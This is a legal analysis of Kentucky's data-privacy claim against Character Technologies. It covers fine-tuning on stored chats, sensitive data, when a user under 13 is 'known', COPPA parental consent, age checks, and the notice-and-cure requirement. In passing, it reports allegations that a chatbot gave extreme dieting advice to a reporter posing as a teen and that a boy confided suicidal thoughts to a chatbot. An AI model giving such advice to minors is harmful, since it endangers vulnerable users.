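Coleman alleges that the company "retroactively" used stored data for fine-tuning. The closest match in the Data Protection Act is the new-purpose rule in section 3617(1)(b), but he makes this allegation under the Consumer Protection Act, not in Count III.

If the company fine-tunes a model in March 2026 on a chat from March 2023, the Act covers that use because the processing happens in 2026. The rule has no exception for data that a business already held when the Act took effect. The Act doesn't cover training that finished in 2025, because it was not yet in force.

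The next step is to establish which purposes the company had disclosed. The rule refers to purposes "as disclosed to the consumer" without fixing a date. Coleman would want to use the policy in force when the user typed the message, since that is the one the user could have read, while the company would prefer its current policy. Coleman's reading makes more sense of a rule against new purposes, because otherwise a company could avoid the rule by adding a purpose to its policy the day before using the data for it.

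If the disclosed purpose was only to provide the chat service, the company can still train on the chat if training is reasonably necessary to that purpose or compatible with it. Coleman must therefore show that it is neither. Necessity is easier for him to disprove, because the service was already running and could presumably have kept running without this conversation in the training set.

Compatibility is a closer question, and the Act's definitions don't include the word. The company would argue that better replies benefit the people who wrote the chats, and that this is far from selling their secrets to advertisers. Coleman would reply that a person confiding in a character expects an answer, not that her words will help shape the model's replies to strangers. He could add that she has no practical way to undo that effect. The company's argument would be weaker if it licensed the improved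 model to another business, because the benefit would then go well beyond the service she used.

If training fails on both grounds, the company needs consent. KRS 367.3611(6) requires a "clear affirmative act" showing agreement that is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. One click accepting a long set of terms at sign-up seems unlikely to count as specific agreement to fine-tuning.

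A lawyer for the company would surely also describe fine-tuning as internal research to develop or improve its products. Virginia's law, which Kentucky's largely tracks, does not restrict a controller's use of data for such research. Coleman could respond that an allowance this wide would mean the new-purpose rule barely restricts any company that trains models.

### Which subjects make a chat sensitive?

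Sensitive data has four branches in KRS 367.3611(28). One depends on the age of the user and covers personal data from a known child. The others depend on what the data is:

- personal data indicating racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, a "mental or physical health diagnosis", sexual orientation, or citizenship or immigration status;
- genetic or biometric data that a business processes to identify a specific person;
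- precise geolocation data, meaning a location accurate to within 1,750 feet.

The technology trade association CCIA (2024) had given the same list in a summary by June 2024, about 18 months before the Act took effect.

The last two categories in that list add little to the Act's coverage of chatbot conversations. Character.AI's audio calls would be biometric data only if somebody generated a voiceprint or something similar to identify the speaker. The definition of precise geolocation excludes "the content of communications", so a home address that a child types into a chat is not precise geolocation data under the Act.

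That leaves the subjects in the first category, where "diagnosis" is much narrower than "health". Suppose three Kentuckians write to a character in 2026.

- An adult writes, "My doctor says I have bipolar disorder." This indicates a mental health diagnosis, so the message is sensitive and the company needs his consent to process it.
- Another adult writes, "I haven't wanted to get up all week and nothing feels worth doing." She names no illness and no doctor. Her message is personal data, and the duties on security, new purposes and deletion still apply, but it is probably not sensitive.
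- A 15-year-old writes, "I think I like girls, and I haven't told anyone." This indicates sexual orientation, so it is sensitive whatever her age. She is too old to be a child under the Act, so the consent the company needs is her own and not a parent's, which in her case may be a relief.

The woman's message gets the least protection, though it may call for the most care. The complaint contains a real example of the same gap. The Florida boy had recently been diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder, and he also told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. Had the Act been in force, a message naming the diagnoses would have been sensitive, but on a narrow reading, one that mentioned only the suicidal thoughts would not.

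Coleman could argue for a broader reading because lawmakers wrote "indicating" a diagnosis, not "stating" one. A week in bed with no interest in anything may indicate depression to a reader who knows the symptoms. The company's software also checks for such signs, and since October 2024 it has shown users a suicide-prevention message when they type certain phrases. Coleman could say the company cannot treat those phrases as a sign of danger and also claim that they indicate nothing about mental health. The Illinois Attorney General has also called chats of this kind sensitive data.

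The company would reply that a diagnosis is a conclusion, normally a clinician's, about what illness somebody has, and that a warning triggered by a phrase is not one. The rest of the Act supports this. Lawmakers used the broader word "health" when defining profiling, so they knew how to cover more than diagnoses. Connecticut's privacy law, passed two years before Kentucky's, covers a health "condition or diagnosis". When the Kentucky General Assembly amended the definitions in 2026, it left the list of sensitive data unchanged. The Kentucky Attorney General, who enforces the Act, repeats "mental or physical health diagnosis" in the guide *Rights of Kentuckians under the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act* without suggesting that it means anything wider. The Illinois statement uses "sensitive" in the everyday sense and is not an interpretation of Kentucky law.

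The narrow reading looks stronger for the woman's message alone. Coleman's case would improve if the company's software also labelled her account "likely depression", because that label comes much closer to indicating a diagnosis.

Role-play makes all of these categories harder to apply. A user who writes "I'm a Catholic priest with a bad heart" may be telling the truth or playing a part, and the company often can't tell which. The company also can't know that a message is sensitive until it has already collected it. The practical solution would be to ask every user for consent before the first chat, on a screen that explains what people tend to reveal and what the company does with it. Pressing "send" shows only that a user agrees to get a reply, not that they have given specific and informed consent to years of storage or to training, though the company might claim it is enough.

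Coleman doesn't use any of these subject-based categories in Count III, though they would avoid two of his difficulties. They protect teenagers and adults as well as children under 13, and they don't require him to prove that the company knew anybody's age.

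## When does a chatbot company know that a user is under 13?

The Data Protection Act protects the data of a "known child", but lawmakers did not explain what a company must know or how certain it must be. The company's knowledge matters more to Count III than the subject of any conversation. A 12-year-old's chat about dragons is sensitive data only if the company knows her age; otherwise it is ordinary personal data.

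### The wording of the Act

The protection depends on two definitions in KRS 367.3611. Subsection (5) gives "child" the same meaning as in COPPA (15 U.S.C. sec. 6501), which is anyone under 13. Subsection (28) lists "the personal data collected from a known child" as a kind of sensitive data. The Kentucky General Assembly defined 32 terms in that section but did not define "known child" or any kind of knowledge. The version that takes effect in July 2027 does not define them either.

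This provision does not protect users aged 13 to 17, even if the company knows their ages. Kentucky's Act, unlike some other states' laws, has no category for teenagers, so it treats a 15-year-old's chats the same as a 40-year-old's. Dolen and Pinto also put the cutoff at 13. Coleman describes the cutoff correctly in paragraph 137 of the complaint, but in paragraph 138 he accuses the defendants of processing "minors' personal data", a term that ordinarily covers everyone under 18.

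Much of Coleman's evidence concerns teenagers. Besides the two deaths and the surveys, he cites a reporter who claimed to be 16 and got extreme dieting advice from a "pro-anorexia" chatbot. He could prove all of that without showing that the company mishandled the data of any known child under 13.

### How much knowledge is enough?

A court could read "known" in at least three ways.

On the narrowest reading, the company must have actual knowledge, meaning it is aware that a particular user is under 13. This reading is closest to the ordinary meaning of "know", and it is also the standard COPPA applies to services not aimed at children. Kentucky's lawmakers borrowed their definition of a child from COPPA.

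A somewhat wider reading would include wilful blindness, which treats a company as knowing a fact it deliberately avoided learning. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so carelessness is not enough. A chatbot company might meet that test if its safety team reported that hundreds of accounts seemed to belong to primary-school pupils and a manager told the team to stop looking. Under California's privacy law, a business that wilfully disregards a consumer's age is treated as knowing it. Kentucky's law has no such express rule, and the company would argue that lawmakers left it out on purpose. Coleman could answer that courts have long treated wilful blindness as a form of knowledge, so the law did not need to mention it.

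Under the widest reading, the company counts as knowing that a user is under 13 if a reasonable business would have realised it from the same information. This reading would suit Coleman best, since he would not have to prove what anybody at the company believed. It is also the hardest to support from the text, because lawmakers who wanted to cover every child a company should have recognised are unlikely to have chosen the word "known".

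A bill introduced in February 2026, a month after Coleman sued, would have settled some of this. It used both standards. It would have protected any user under 18 whom a service "knows or should have known" to be a minor. For certain parental controls for children under 13, it required actual knowledge, which it defined broadly as "all information and inferences known to" the service about a person's age. That included the age the user had entered and any age the service had attributed to them for marketing or product development. If the age used for marketing conflicted with the age the user had entered, the service would have had to ignore the entered age.

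The House sent the bill to a committee on 20 February, and it went no further, according to the official record of the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 633* (2026). A stalled bill is poor evidence of what an earlier law means. Coleman could argue that it would only have clarified the Act, and the company could argue that legislators wouldn't propose adding something the Act already contained. But the bill does show that either standard is easy to draft when a legislature wants it.

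The likeliest result is actual knowledge, with wilful blindness as its equivalent. No court has decided the point under Kentucky's Act.

Whichever reading a court adopts, it will also have to distinguish knowing that some users are under 13 from knowing that a particular user is. A company with 20 million monthly users can be almost certain that some of them are ten years old. But the Act refers to data collected from "a known child", which suggests that the company must know a specific account belongs to a child. Coleman's allegation in paragraph 130 that the defendants knew their chatbots would attract children under 13 is therefore not enough by itself to show that any particular user was a known child.

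It may also matter when the company learns a user's age. Suppose it learns in June that a user is 12 and still has the chats she wrote in January. The company could argue that it did not collect those chats from a known child, because it did not know her age at the time. Coleman would reply that storage is a form of processing, so the company is now processing data it collected from someone it knows to be a child. His reading makes more sense, because the company's reading would let it keep and use a child's old chats indefinitely after learning her age.

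### Does it matter that a service appeals to children?

COPPA can also apply to a company that does not know its users' ages. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces COPPA through a regulation called the COPPA Rule. According to the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), the Rule applies to services with actual knowledge that they are collecting personal information from children under 13, and to services "directed to" such children. A service directed to children must generally treat every visitor as a child.

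The FTC decides whether a service is directed to children by considering all the circumstances, including its intended audience, actual audience, content and marketing. Part of a service can be directed to children even if the rest is not. Coleman alleges that Character.AI's popular characters include some from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, all programmes for young children. He could argue that the pages for those characters are a part of the service directed to children.

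The company could reply that, according to the FTC, a service is not directed to children merely because it includes content suitable for them. It could also point out that Coleman says both the company and its users made characters, but doesn't say which of them made these. It could add that adults may also enjoy talking to a cartoon dog.

A further obstacle is the FTC's "mixed audience" category, which covers services that are directed to children but do not have them as their main audience. Such a service may ask visitors their ages and apply COPPA only to those it identifies as under 13. It must ask neutrally, without a default age or any encouragement to lie, and, with limited exceptions, before it collects other personal information. If Character.AI met those conditions, COPPA would let it treat a 12-year-old who claimed to be 21 as an adult unless it learned otherwise.

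This second trigger probably does not apply under Kentucky's law. KRS 367.3617(1)(e) requires a controller to process sensitive data "collected from a known child" in accordance with COPPA. Lawmakers borrowed COPPA's age limit and procedure, but the state duty to follow them begins only once there is a known child. Coleman could argue that the provision brings in all of COPPA, including its rule for services directed to children, and that a company running such a service knows that its visitors include children. But the cartoon characters are more useful to him as evidence that the company expected young children, which would support an argument about wilful blindness.

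### What verifiable parental consent requires

Once a company knows that a user is under 13, it normally needs verifiable parental consent before it can keep collecting her chats. For a chatbot, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The company asks the child for a parent's contact details. COPPA lets it collect these in order to seek consent, but it must delete them if the parent does not agree within a reasonable time.
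2. The company sends the parent a notice stating what information it wants from the child, how it will use that information, and which third parties will receive it and why. The notice must also explain that the parent can allow the company to use the information without letting it pass the information to others, except where the service depends on that.
3. The company checks that the person replying is the parent. Its method must be "reasonably calculated, in light of available technology" to do so.
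4. The parent agrees to the collection and use, and agrees separately to any disclosure to third parties that the service does not need.
5. The company can then collect the child's chats. The parent can later review what it has collected, have it deleted and stop further collection.

The third step is the difficult one, because a child can pose as a parent as easily as she can enter a false birthdate. A company can have the parent use a credit card, debit card or online payment system that notifies the account holder of each transaction. It can ask multiple-choice questions that a 12-year-old in the household could not answer. It can compare the parent's photo identification with an image of the parent's face, have trained staff confirm the match, and promptly delete both. Older methods include a signed form and a telephone call to trained staff.

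Parents may not bother to use the card method. Until 2025 it required a real payment. One organisation that runs an FTC-approved compliance programme told the agency that parents offered this method used it at most 11% of the time, even when they knew they would get a refund. The FTC dropped the payment requirement in the hope that more parents would use a card. The same organisation warned that children under 13 increasingly have their own debit cards, though the FTC noted that the organisation had supplied no data on this.

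Under KRS 367.3613(4), a business that meets COPPA's requirements for verifiable parental consent has also met "any obligation to obtain parental consent" under the Act, so it doesn't need a second consent system. Even with a parent's permission, it must still keep the chats secure and obey the Act's limits on collecting data and using it for new purposes.

The detailed methods above are probably part of Kentucky law, though a company might argue otherwise because Kentucky's Act cites COPPA and not the FTC's Rule. In COPPA, Congress told the FTC to write the Rule and made it unlawful to collect children's information in a way that violates it, so a company that breaks the Rule can hardly be processing data "in accordance with" COPPA.

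### The 2025 amendments and AI training

The FTC published its latest amendments to the Rule on 22 April 2025. They took effect on 23 June 2025, but companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them, so Character Technologies could still follow the older version when Coleman sued in January 2026. An injunction about its future conduct would have to take the amendments into account.

The change closest to Coleman's complaint concerns the use of children's data to train AI. In its commentary on the amendments, the FTC says that disclosing a child's information to a third party "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral to a service, so a company needs separate parental consent to do it. If Character Technologies gave an 11-year-old's chats to another company to train that company's model, the parent's general permission for the child to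 use Character.AI would not cover the disclosure.

The separate consent described in Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule Changes Include AI Training Consent Requirement* (2025) is for disclosures to third parties, a narrower rule than the title could suggest. Coleman alleges that Character Technologies trained its own model, for which the company would need ordinary parental consent, based on a notice describing how it will use the child's information. If the notice mentioned only conversation with characters, a parent could fairly say that she had not agreed to fine-tuning.

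The amendments also require a company to publish its business need for keeping children's information and a timetable for deleting it, as Data Protection Report notes. The Data Protection Act itself has no such deadline, so COPPA may give a known child's chats a storage limit that other Kentuckians' chats lack. To respond to a request, a service can collect a recording of a child's voice without consent if it deletes the recording immediately afterwards, but this exception would be little help to a company that kept a transcript.

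### How Character.AI has checked ages

For about three years after its launch in 2022, Character.AI relied on whatever birthdate a user entered, according to the Kentucky Attorney General. The company treated users differently based on that date, so its measures for minors did not affect a child who had claimed to be an adult. In October 2024 it announced changes to its models for minors, and in December it said it would limit minors to characters that its safety staff had reviewed.

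The parental reports Character.AI introduced in March 2025 had a similar weakness. Coleman, citing press coverage, says a teenager could stop the reports by changing the account's email address, or could open another account with a false birthdate.

On 29 October 2025, the company said it would identify users under 18, limit their time on the service and then end their open-ended chats by late November (the complaint gives both 24 and 25 November). According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than its peers'. It also said it had begun to introduce age assurance in the United States. Age assurance methods range from asking for a birthdate, to estimating age from a person's face or behaviour, to inspecting an identity document.

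Minors could still use other features, such as Stories, in which a user sets up a scenario and watches characters act it out. The company would therefore still have been processing data from declared minors when the Data Protection Act took effect, though probably far less than before.

Coleman alleges that the new checks do not work, but the public evidence for this is thin. He pleads it partly "upon information and belief", meaning that he believes it but has not yet proved it. His most specific example is the *60 Minutes* broadcast of 7 December 2025, whose researchers logged in with a fake age. He says they did so after the company announced its changes, but the changes may not have taken effect by then. Even a later test would show only that someone could get past the checks, not how often children do.

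Judging an age check requires knowing the share of children it misses and the share of older people it wrongly labels as children. Coleman gives neither rate. Both matter to the legal question as well as the practical one, because they determine how far the company can rely on a label.

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 users are under 13. An estimator flags 90% of the children, and also 5% of everyone else. It flags 900 children and 4,950 older people, so the probability that a flagged user is under 13 is

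900 / (900 + 4,950) ≈ 15%.

Few people would say that the company knows the age of someone in that group. If the company makes the estimator more cautious, so that it flags 60% of the children and only 0.2% of the rest, the probability that a flagged user is under 13 rises to about 75%, but the estimator misses 400 children instead of 100. These numbers are invented, but any service with relatively few young children will face the same trade-off. The cut-off at 13 makes the trade-off worse because a 12-year-old and a 13-year-old look and write much alike.

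### What the complaint offers on each side

Coleman's most helpful allegation, in paragraph 32, is that the defendants track usage by age group, "including declared minors and children under 13". If the company's records contain a separate group for users under 13, somebody chose to create it, and the company could presumably list the accounts in it. But the phrase doesn't make clear whether these children declared their ages or the company estimated their number using a survey or an outside data firm. An estimate would not show which users were under 13.

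He also alleges in paragraph 110 that a minor sent the company a complaint in June 2025. The minor's message is redacted in the January version, but a company can clearly learn a user's age from such complaints. If a child writes to the help desk, "I'm 11 and this character scared me", and an employee reads it, the company has good reason to know that the child is under 13.

In paragraph 113, however, Coleman remarks in passing that the company's promise to start identifying minors suggests "that they do not know which of its users are minors". He means this as a criticism of its safety measures, but the defence could quote it against Count III. His criticism in paragraph 131 that the company had no effective age gates or identity checks presents a similar problem. A lack of checks makes the company look worse under the Consumer Protection Act, but it may also make actual knowledge harder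 to prove under the Data Protection Act.

Coleman can partly reconcile the two. The company knew the ages of children who told the truth but did not know which supposed adults were lying. This fits the account figures that the states gave when they objected to the sale of user data. Giella reports that those figures include more than 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors, but she gives no separate figure for under-13s, which Coleman needs for Count III. For the children who lied, he would need further evidence, such as an internal message in which staff discussed signs of young users and decided not to follow them up.

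### Two 12-year-olds

Two hypothetical Kentucky girls, both aged 12, sign up in 2026. Maya enters her real birthdate. Ruth enters one that makes her 21, but a week later she tells a character, "I'm in sixth grade", when most American children are 11 or 12.

Maya is a known child on any of the three readings. The company asked her age and stored her answer, so it can't deny knowing it, even though no employee looked at the entry. It must refuse her an account or get a parent's consent before it collects her chats. If the company turns her away and someone uses the same device two minutes later to open an account with a birthdate nine years earlier, it has reason to doubt the second date.

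Ruth's case depends on what happens to her sentence. At first it is one line in a very large store of chats. The company has the information but has not noticed it, so it does not have actual knowledge in any ordinary sense.

But the model did process the sentence to produce a reply. The character may even answer, "Sixth grade! Do you like your teachers?" Coleman could argue that the company chose this software to deal with its customers and is responsible for what it takes in. The company would answer that a corporation normally knows things through its people, and that the model used Ruth's words to predict a suitable reply without anyone deciding how old she was. The company has the stronger argument if nothing else happens to the sentence. If processing alone counted as knowledge, the company would know every fact that any user had ever typed, and almost every child who had mentioned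 her age would count as "known."

The case for knowledge is stronger if the company runs a second program to look for signs of age, and that program labels Ruth's account "probably under 13". The company has then designed a system to reach a conclusion about her and has stored the result. The FTC's approach to online advertising supports treating this as knowledge. Advertising companies often pass on an automatic signal that a user is a child, and the FTC says that a company receiving one has actual knowledge, though usually no person reads it. Such a signal normally reports what another business has already determined, while Ruth's label is a guess, so the comparison is imperfect, though it becomes closer as the guess becomes stronger.

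Giella reports that, according to the states objecting to the sale of Character Technologies' data, the data includes risk scores that the company assigned to flagged users. Her report doesn't indicate that these scores record age. But they do show that the company can attach software-generated conclusions to an account, which would make it harder for the company to argue that it was technically unable to notice a user's age.

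| What the company has | Actual knowledge | Wilful blindness | Should have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's true birthdate | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Ruth's sentence in an unread chat | Probably not | Only if the company avoided looking | Arguable |
| A stored label, "probably under 13" | Arguable; depends on accuracy | Likely if staff deliberately ignore it | Probably |
| Ruth's sentence, read by a moderator | Probably, if the context is clear | Likely if the moderator is told to ignore it | Yes |

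Even a moderator who reads "I'm in sixth grade" needs context to judge whether the user is under 13. On a role-playing service, an adult may have written the line for an invented character, and a sixth grader who has repeated a year may be 13. A sensible company would treat the sentence as a reason to check. If Ruth also mentions her twelfth birthday party, her school bus and a spelling test, those explanations become hard to believe.

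### Would better checks mean less privacy?

A company could look for children like Ruth by checking every user's age, but it would then have to collect more information from adults and teenagers as well. Several commenters on the FTC's amendments raised this objection to a proposal that would have rewarded companies for analysing their audiences' ages. An industry commenter added that age estimation could be unreliable or biased, could burden small businesses and could unconstitutionally restrict access to speech. The FTC did not adopt the proposal.

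Companies also have a legal reason not to check users' ages, because checking may reveal children to whom they owe duties. A company that accepts every birthdate can say it never knew. One organisation told the FTC that an exemption would let companies study their audiences without fear of creating evidence against themselves. That fear is rational under a rule based purely on actual knowledge, which is perhaps the best policy argument for a rule that also covers wilful blindness.

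COPPA also complicated age checks because a selfie that a child takes to prove her age is itself personal information. A company might therefore need a parent's consent before it could find out whether consent was required. In 2025 the FTC declined to recognize an exception for such photographs under its COPPA Rule. FTC leaders acknowledged the "chicken-versus-egg" difficulty at a workshop on 28 January 2026, according to Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification* (2026).

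On 25 February the FTC voted 2–0 for a policy statement meant to remove this obstacle (Bloomberg Government, *FTC Won’t Bring Privacy Cases Over Age Verification Tech*, 2026). The agency will not bring a COPPA case against a general or mixed-audience service for collecting information solely to check age, even without a parent's prior consent. To qualify, the company must use and keep the information only for the age check, explain what it is doing, protect the data, make sure its contractors do the same, and choose a reasonably accurate method (Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC Issues COPPA Policy Statement on Age Verification*, 2026). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said that checking ages creates no new duties under COPPA but helps a company identify when existing ones apply, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

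The statement is only a promise about what the FTC will do. It does not amend the Rule or stop Coleman from enforcing Kentucky law, and a company may still have violated COPPA even if the FTC chooses not to sue it. Still, it would be strange for Coleman to challenge a company's careful age check after suing it for not having one.

The privacy objection to age checks is weaker for Character.AI than for most websites, because the service already holds people's private conversations. A face scan that the company deletes within minutes adds little to that. An identity document reveals more, because it can link a legal name to an account that someone opened under an invented one, perhaps to discuss things they would tell nobody else. A reasonable compromise would be to ask everyone for a birthdate, look for contradictions such as Ruth's, and request stronger proof only from people whose accounts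 contain them. Most adults would then only have to give a birthdate, but software would have to search private chats for clues about age, and it would sometimes wrongly flag adults, such as a 30-year-old who likes school stories.

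## What does the privacy count ask for, and can it succeed as written?

In Count III, Coleman accuses Character Technologies only of a future violation, so the state would not win penalties on that count even if he proved that the company knew exactly which Kentucky users were under 13. The public complaint also doesn't mention the written warning that the Data Protection Act requires before a lawsuit. Coleman can probably still bring a sound claim under the Act, but he would have to do more than reword the count.

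### Four paragraphs in the future tense

In Count III of the complaint in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026, paragraphs 136–139), Kentucky Attorney General Coleman asks the court to declare that the defendants' conduct, "if continued, will violate" the Act, and to order them to stop (paragraph 139). He alleges that their "ongoing collection and processing" of minors' data "will violate the KCDPA upon its effective date" (paragraph 138), which he correctly gives as 1 January 2026 (paragraph 137).

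The future tense is strange in a complaint filed on 8 January, because the law took effect on 1 January. Most likely, somebody drafted the count in the autumn and nobody updated it. Most of the web pages cited in the complaint were accessed in November 2025. A few were accessed on 6 or 7 January, so the lawyers were still revising other parts just before they filed. But the future tense was at least partly deliberate, because the count's heading includes the words "Declaratory and Prospective Relief".

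Press and law-firm reports described the claim less precisely. Dolen and Pinto wrote that the company, according to the complaint, "violated" the Act, and The Record's headline said Kentucky alleges that it "violates data law". Frankfurt Kurnit reported that the state also wanted monetary damages, which is roughly right for the suit as a whole but wrong for Count III. Coleman's own lawyers were just as imprecise in their motion to seal the full complaint, filed the same day, which said the company's data collection "is violative of" the Act. A motion can't add a claim to a complaint, so Count III remains a claim about the future.

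Pleading it this way means Coleman doesn't have to prove that the company broke the Act during its first week in force. To prove that, he would have had to find a known child in Kentucky whose data the company was processing that week without a parent's consent. But he gives up any penalty for that week, and he has to show that the conduct was likely enough to continue for a court to rule on it.

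### Notice, cure and penalties

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and the Kentucky General Assembly set out how in KRS 367.3627:

1. The attorney general gives the company 30 days' written notice, naming the specific provisions that he alleges "have been or are being violated".
2. The company can use those 30 days to cure the violation. It must also promise in writing that it has done so and that "no further violations shall occur".
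3. If it does both, the attorney general cannot sue it for damages.
4. If it keeps violating the Act after the 30 days, or breaks its written promise, he can sue for up to $7,500 for each "continued violation".

The attorney general can also recover the cost of investigating and preparing the case, court costs and attorney's fees. Kentucky's right to cure has no end date, whereas Connecticut's lasted until the end of 2024.

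The section doesn't explain what counts as a cure. For a known child's chats, the company would presumably have to stop collecting them or get a parent's consent, and also do something about the chats it had already stored. It is an open question whether the company would also have to do anything about a model trained on those chats, which could be expensive.

It is also unclear whether the $7,500 is compensation or a penalty. Lawmakers called it "damages", which normally means compensation for a loss, and what a child loses when a company stores her chat would be very hard to price. But under the Kentucky Legislature's *Consumer privacy fund* section, "civil penalties" collected under the Act go into a fund that pays for its enforcement. The $7,500 is the only payment in the Act that could be such a penalty, so a court would probably treat it as one. The Kentucky Attorney General also calls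 it a civil penalty in his public guide to the Act, though he leaves out the word "continued", which makes the penalty sound broader than it is.

KRS 367.3627 doesn't mention injunctions. Virginia's law, on which Kentucky's is largely modelled, expressly lets the attorney general seek one, so the company could argue that Kentucky's lawmakers left that power out on purpose. But the Kentucky Attorney General's *Office of Data Privacy* page lists injunctive relief among the things the office may seek. Coleman can point out that the section lets him "enforce" the Act by bringing an action and refers to "any other relief ordered by the court". His reading is more sensible, since it would be odd if he could collect money for a continuing violation but could not ask a judge to end it.

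The attorney general's power to sue over a violation that hasn't happened yet is less certain. The Consumer Data Protection Act mentions companies "about to engage in" a violation only where it lets him demand documents. The Consumer Protection Act, by contrast, expressly allows him to sue over a practice that someone "is about to use".

### Why doesn't the complaint mention notice?

Coleman may have given notice without saying so in the complaint. His office had been talking with the company for months, by the company's account, and the company had handed over documents. Kentucky's civil rules let a plaintiff cover this sort of requirement with a general statement that he has met all the conditions for suing, but the public complaint has no such statement. A mention of notice could be redacted, but that seems unlikely because Coleman made the redactions to protect the company's confidential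 material, and a letter from his own office would hardly qualify.

Timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. A notice has to identify provisions that "have been or are being violated", and nobody could violate the Act before it took effect on 1 January 2026. The section that creates the notice procedure took effect the same day. Even if Coleman had sent a notice that day, the 30 days would have ended on 31 January, more than three weeks after he sued.

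A notice in November 2025 would not have fit the words of the section, because the company would have had nothing to cure and could not have said truthfully that it had cured a violation. The attorney general could still argue, reasonably as a matter of fairness, that such a letter would have served the same purpose, because the company would have known what he objected to and had time to change it.

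Alternatively, Coleman may have chosen the future tense to avoid the notice requirement. It applies before "any action for violation", and he could argue that a suit about what the company will do is not such an action. This would explain why he asks for no penalty in Count III. The argument would also have been defensible in December 2025, when the Act was about to take effect and valid notice was impossible.

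The argument that the notice requirement covers only suits for money was weak in January. Lawmakers required notice before "any action", then said in the next sentence that a cure bars an action "for damages". They could have used the narrower phrase both times if they had meant to limit the notice requirement. Coleman's office also puts the notice and the 30 days before a lawsuit in its guide, without suggesting that some suits can skip them. The company would surely quote the word "Violation", which begins the heading of Count III, and "is violative of" from the motion to seal.

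Coleman can fairly reply that the 30-day notice period mainly protects companies from paying for mistakes they would have corrected if asked, and that a suit seeking no money doesn't pose that risk. But the company still has to hire lawyers and defend itself in public, and notice would give it a chance to avoid that too.

On the public record, the omission looks like a defect. The section doesn't specify what happens if the attorney general sues too early, so Judge Shepherd might dismiss Count III and let Coleman refile, or might pause it for 30 days. In *Hallstrom v. Tillamook County* (1989), the plaintiffs had sued under a federal waste law that required 60 days' notice. They had notified the county but had not notified the regulators in time, and the US Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have dismissed their case, even though they had won at trial. A Kentucky court interpreting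 a Kentucky law doesn't have to follow that decision, but the company would cite it.

No second lawsuit under the Act seems to have become public by early December 2026, so Coleman's other cases offer no guidance. His office has since sued other technology companies, but under different laws. In June 2026 it brought three suits under consumer-protection and gambling laws, against the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket and the online casino company VGW, according to Law360's *Kentucky AG Says Kalshi And Polymarket Offerings Are Illegal*. The office may well have sent other companies notices under the Data Protection Act, but the public might never hear about them if those companies cured their violations within 30 days.

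### Could a later amendment mend the count?

Coleman could easily amend the complaint to change "will violate" to "has violated." Kentucky's civil rules let a plaintiff amend once without permission before the defendant answers. After that, he needs the defendant's agreement or the judge's permission, which judges are supposed to give freely.

Rewording the complaint would not fix the missing 30-day notice period, however. An amendment about the same conduct is normally treated as filed with the original complaint. Coleman's amendment would therefore date from 8 January, when no valid notice period could have ended.

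The attorney general would do better to send a proper notice, wait 30 days and see whether the violations continue. If they did, he could ask to file a supplemental complaint, which covers events since the original one, or bring a separate suit. The separate suit is safer, because the company could not say that he had started it before giving notice. He would lose very little by starting again, since the $7,500 penalty applies only to violations that continue after the cure period or to a broken promise, so he has no older penalties under this Act to preserve. But he would lose time, and until he gives valid notice, the company can keep violating the Act without incurring penalties under it.

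The notice would have to name the provisions that impose the duties, such as the one on a known child's data, which Count III fails to do. Coleman should also send the notice to each defendant he intends to sue, because the section entitles "a controller or processor" to notice. If he treats the two founders as controllers, he can hardly deny them the same chance to cure.

### Is there an actual controversy?

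Under KRS 418.040, a Kentucky court can issue a declaratory judgment only if there is an actual controversy. This requirement stops people from asking judges for legal advice. In *Veith v. City of Louisville* (1962), Kentucky's highest court explained that judges do not decide speculative rights or duties that may or may not arise in the future. The Kentucky Supreme Court repeated the point in *Foley v. Commonwealth* (2010), requiring a dispute about present rights, duties and liabilities rather than a hypothetical question.

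The words "if continued" leave the count open to that objection, because the company's stated policy already barred minors from open-ended chats by the time Coleman sued. A judge could reasonably ask why the court should rule on something the company says it no longer does.

Coleman answers in paragraph 113 that the changes "can be rolled back at any time". That is true of almost any company policy, and if it were enough by itself, the requirement would mean very little. Federal case law could help him more, because courts distrust defendants who stop when they are sued and could start again once the case is over. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the US Supreme Court put a heavy burden on such a defendant to show that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur. But the *Laidlaw* rule concerns a defendant trying to end a case that is already under way. Character Technologies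 changed its policy before Coleman sued, and he has to show that there was a live dispute on the day he filed.

Coleman has a better argument about the activities the company did not stop. Minors could still use features such as Stories, and the policy did not by itself remove the chats they had already written. Storage counts as processing, so if the company still held the chats of a Kentuckian who had entered an age under 13 on 8 January, it had a duty under the Act at that point. Coleman doesn't mention old chats in Count III, but he accuses the defendants of "processing" as well as collection.

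A court would therefore probably find an actual controversy about stored chats, and perhaps about the remaining features. It is less likely to find one about new open-ended chats, because the company is least likely to know the real ages of any children who still get in by lying about their age.

Even then, the declaration he asks for might not settle much. KRS 418.065 lets a judge refuse to make a declaration that would not end the uncertainty behind the case. If Judge Shepherd declared that processing a known child's data without parental consent violates the Act, he would only be restating the Act, and the company could agree. The parties disagree about when a child is "known" and what the company must do with the data it already has. It would be more useful to ask for a ruling on whether a birthdate typed at sign-up makes a user a known child, or whether the company needs a parent's consent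 to keep chats it collected before 2026.

### What the closing request leaves out

Coleman ends his complaint with a list of everything he wants from the court. He relies there on the Consumer Protection Act and the common law, and never names the Data Protection Act.

If the defendants contest the case, this should not matter much. Kentucky's civil rules require a court to give the winning side whatever relief it is entitled to, even if that side did not ask for it. Coleman also asks for any other relief the court considers just, and he makes his specific request under the Data Protection Act in paragraph 139.

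The gap would matter more if a defendant failed to respond. The summonses gave each defendant 20 days to file a written defence or risk a default judgment for "the relief demanded in the attached complaint". A default judgment cannot go beyond what the plaintiff demanded, so Coleman would have to persuade the judge that a demand in the body of the complaint is enough. It probably is, but he could have avoided the question by adding one line.

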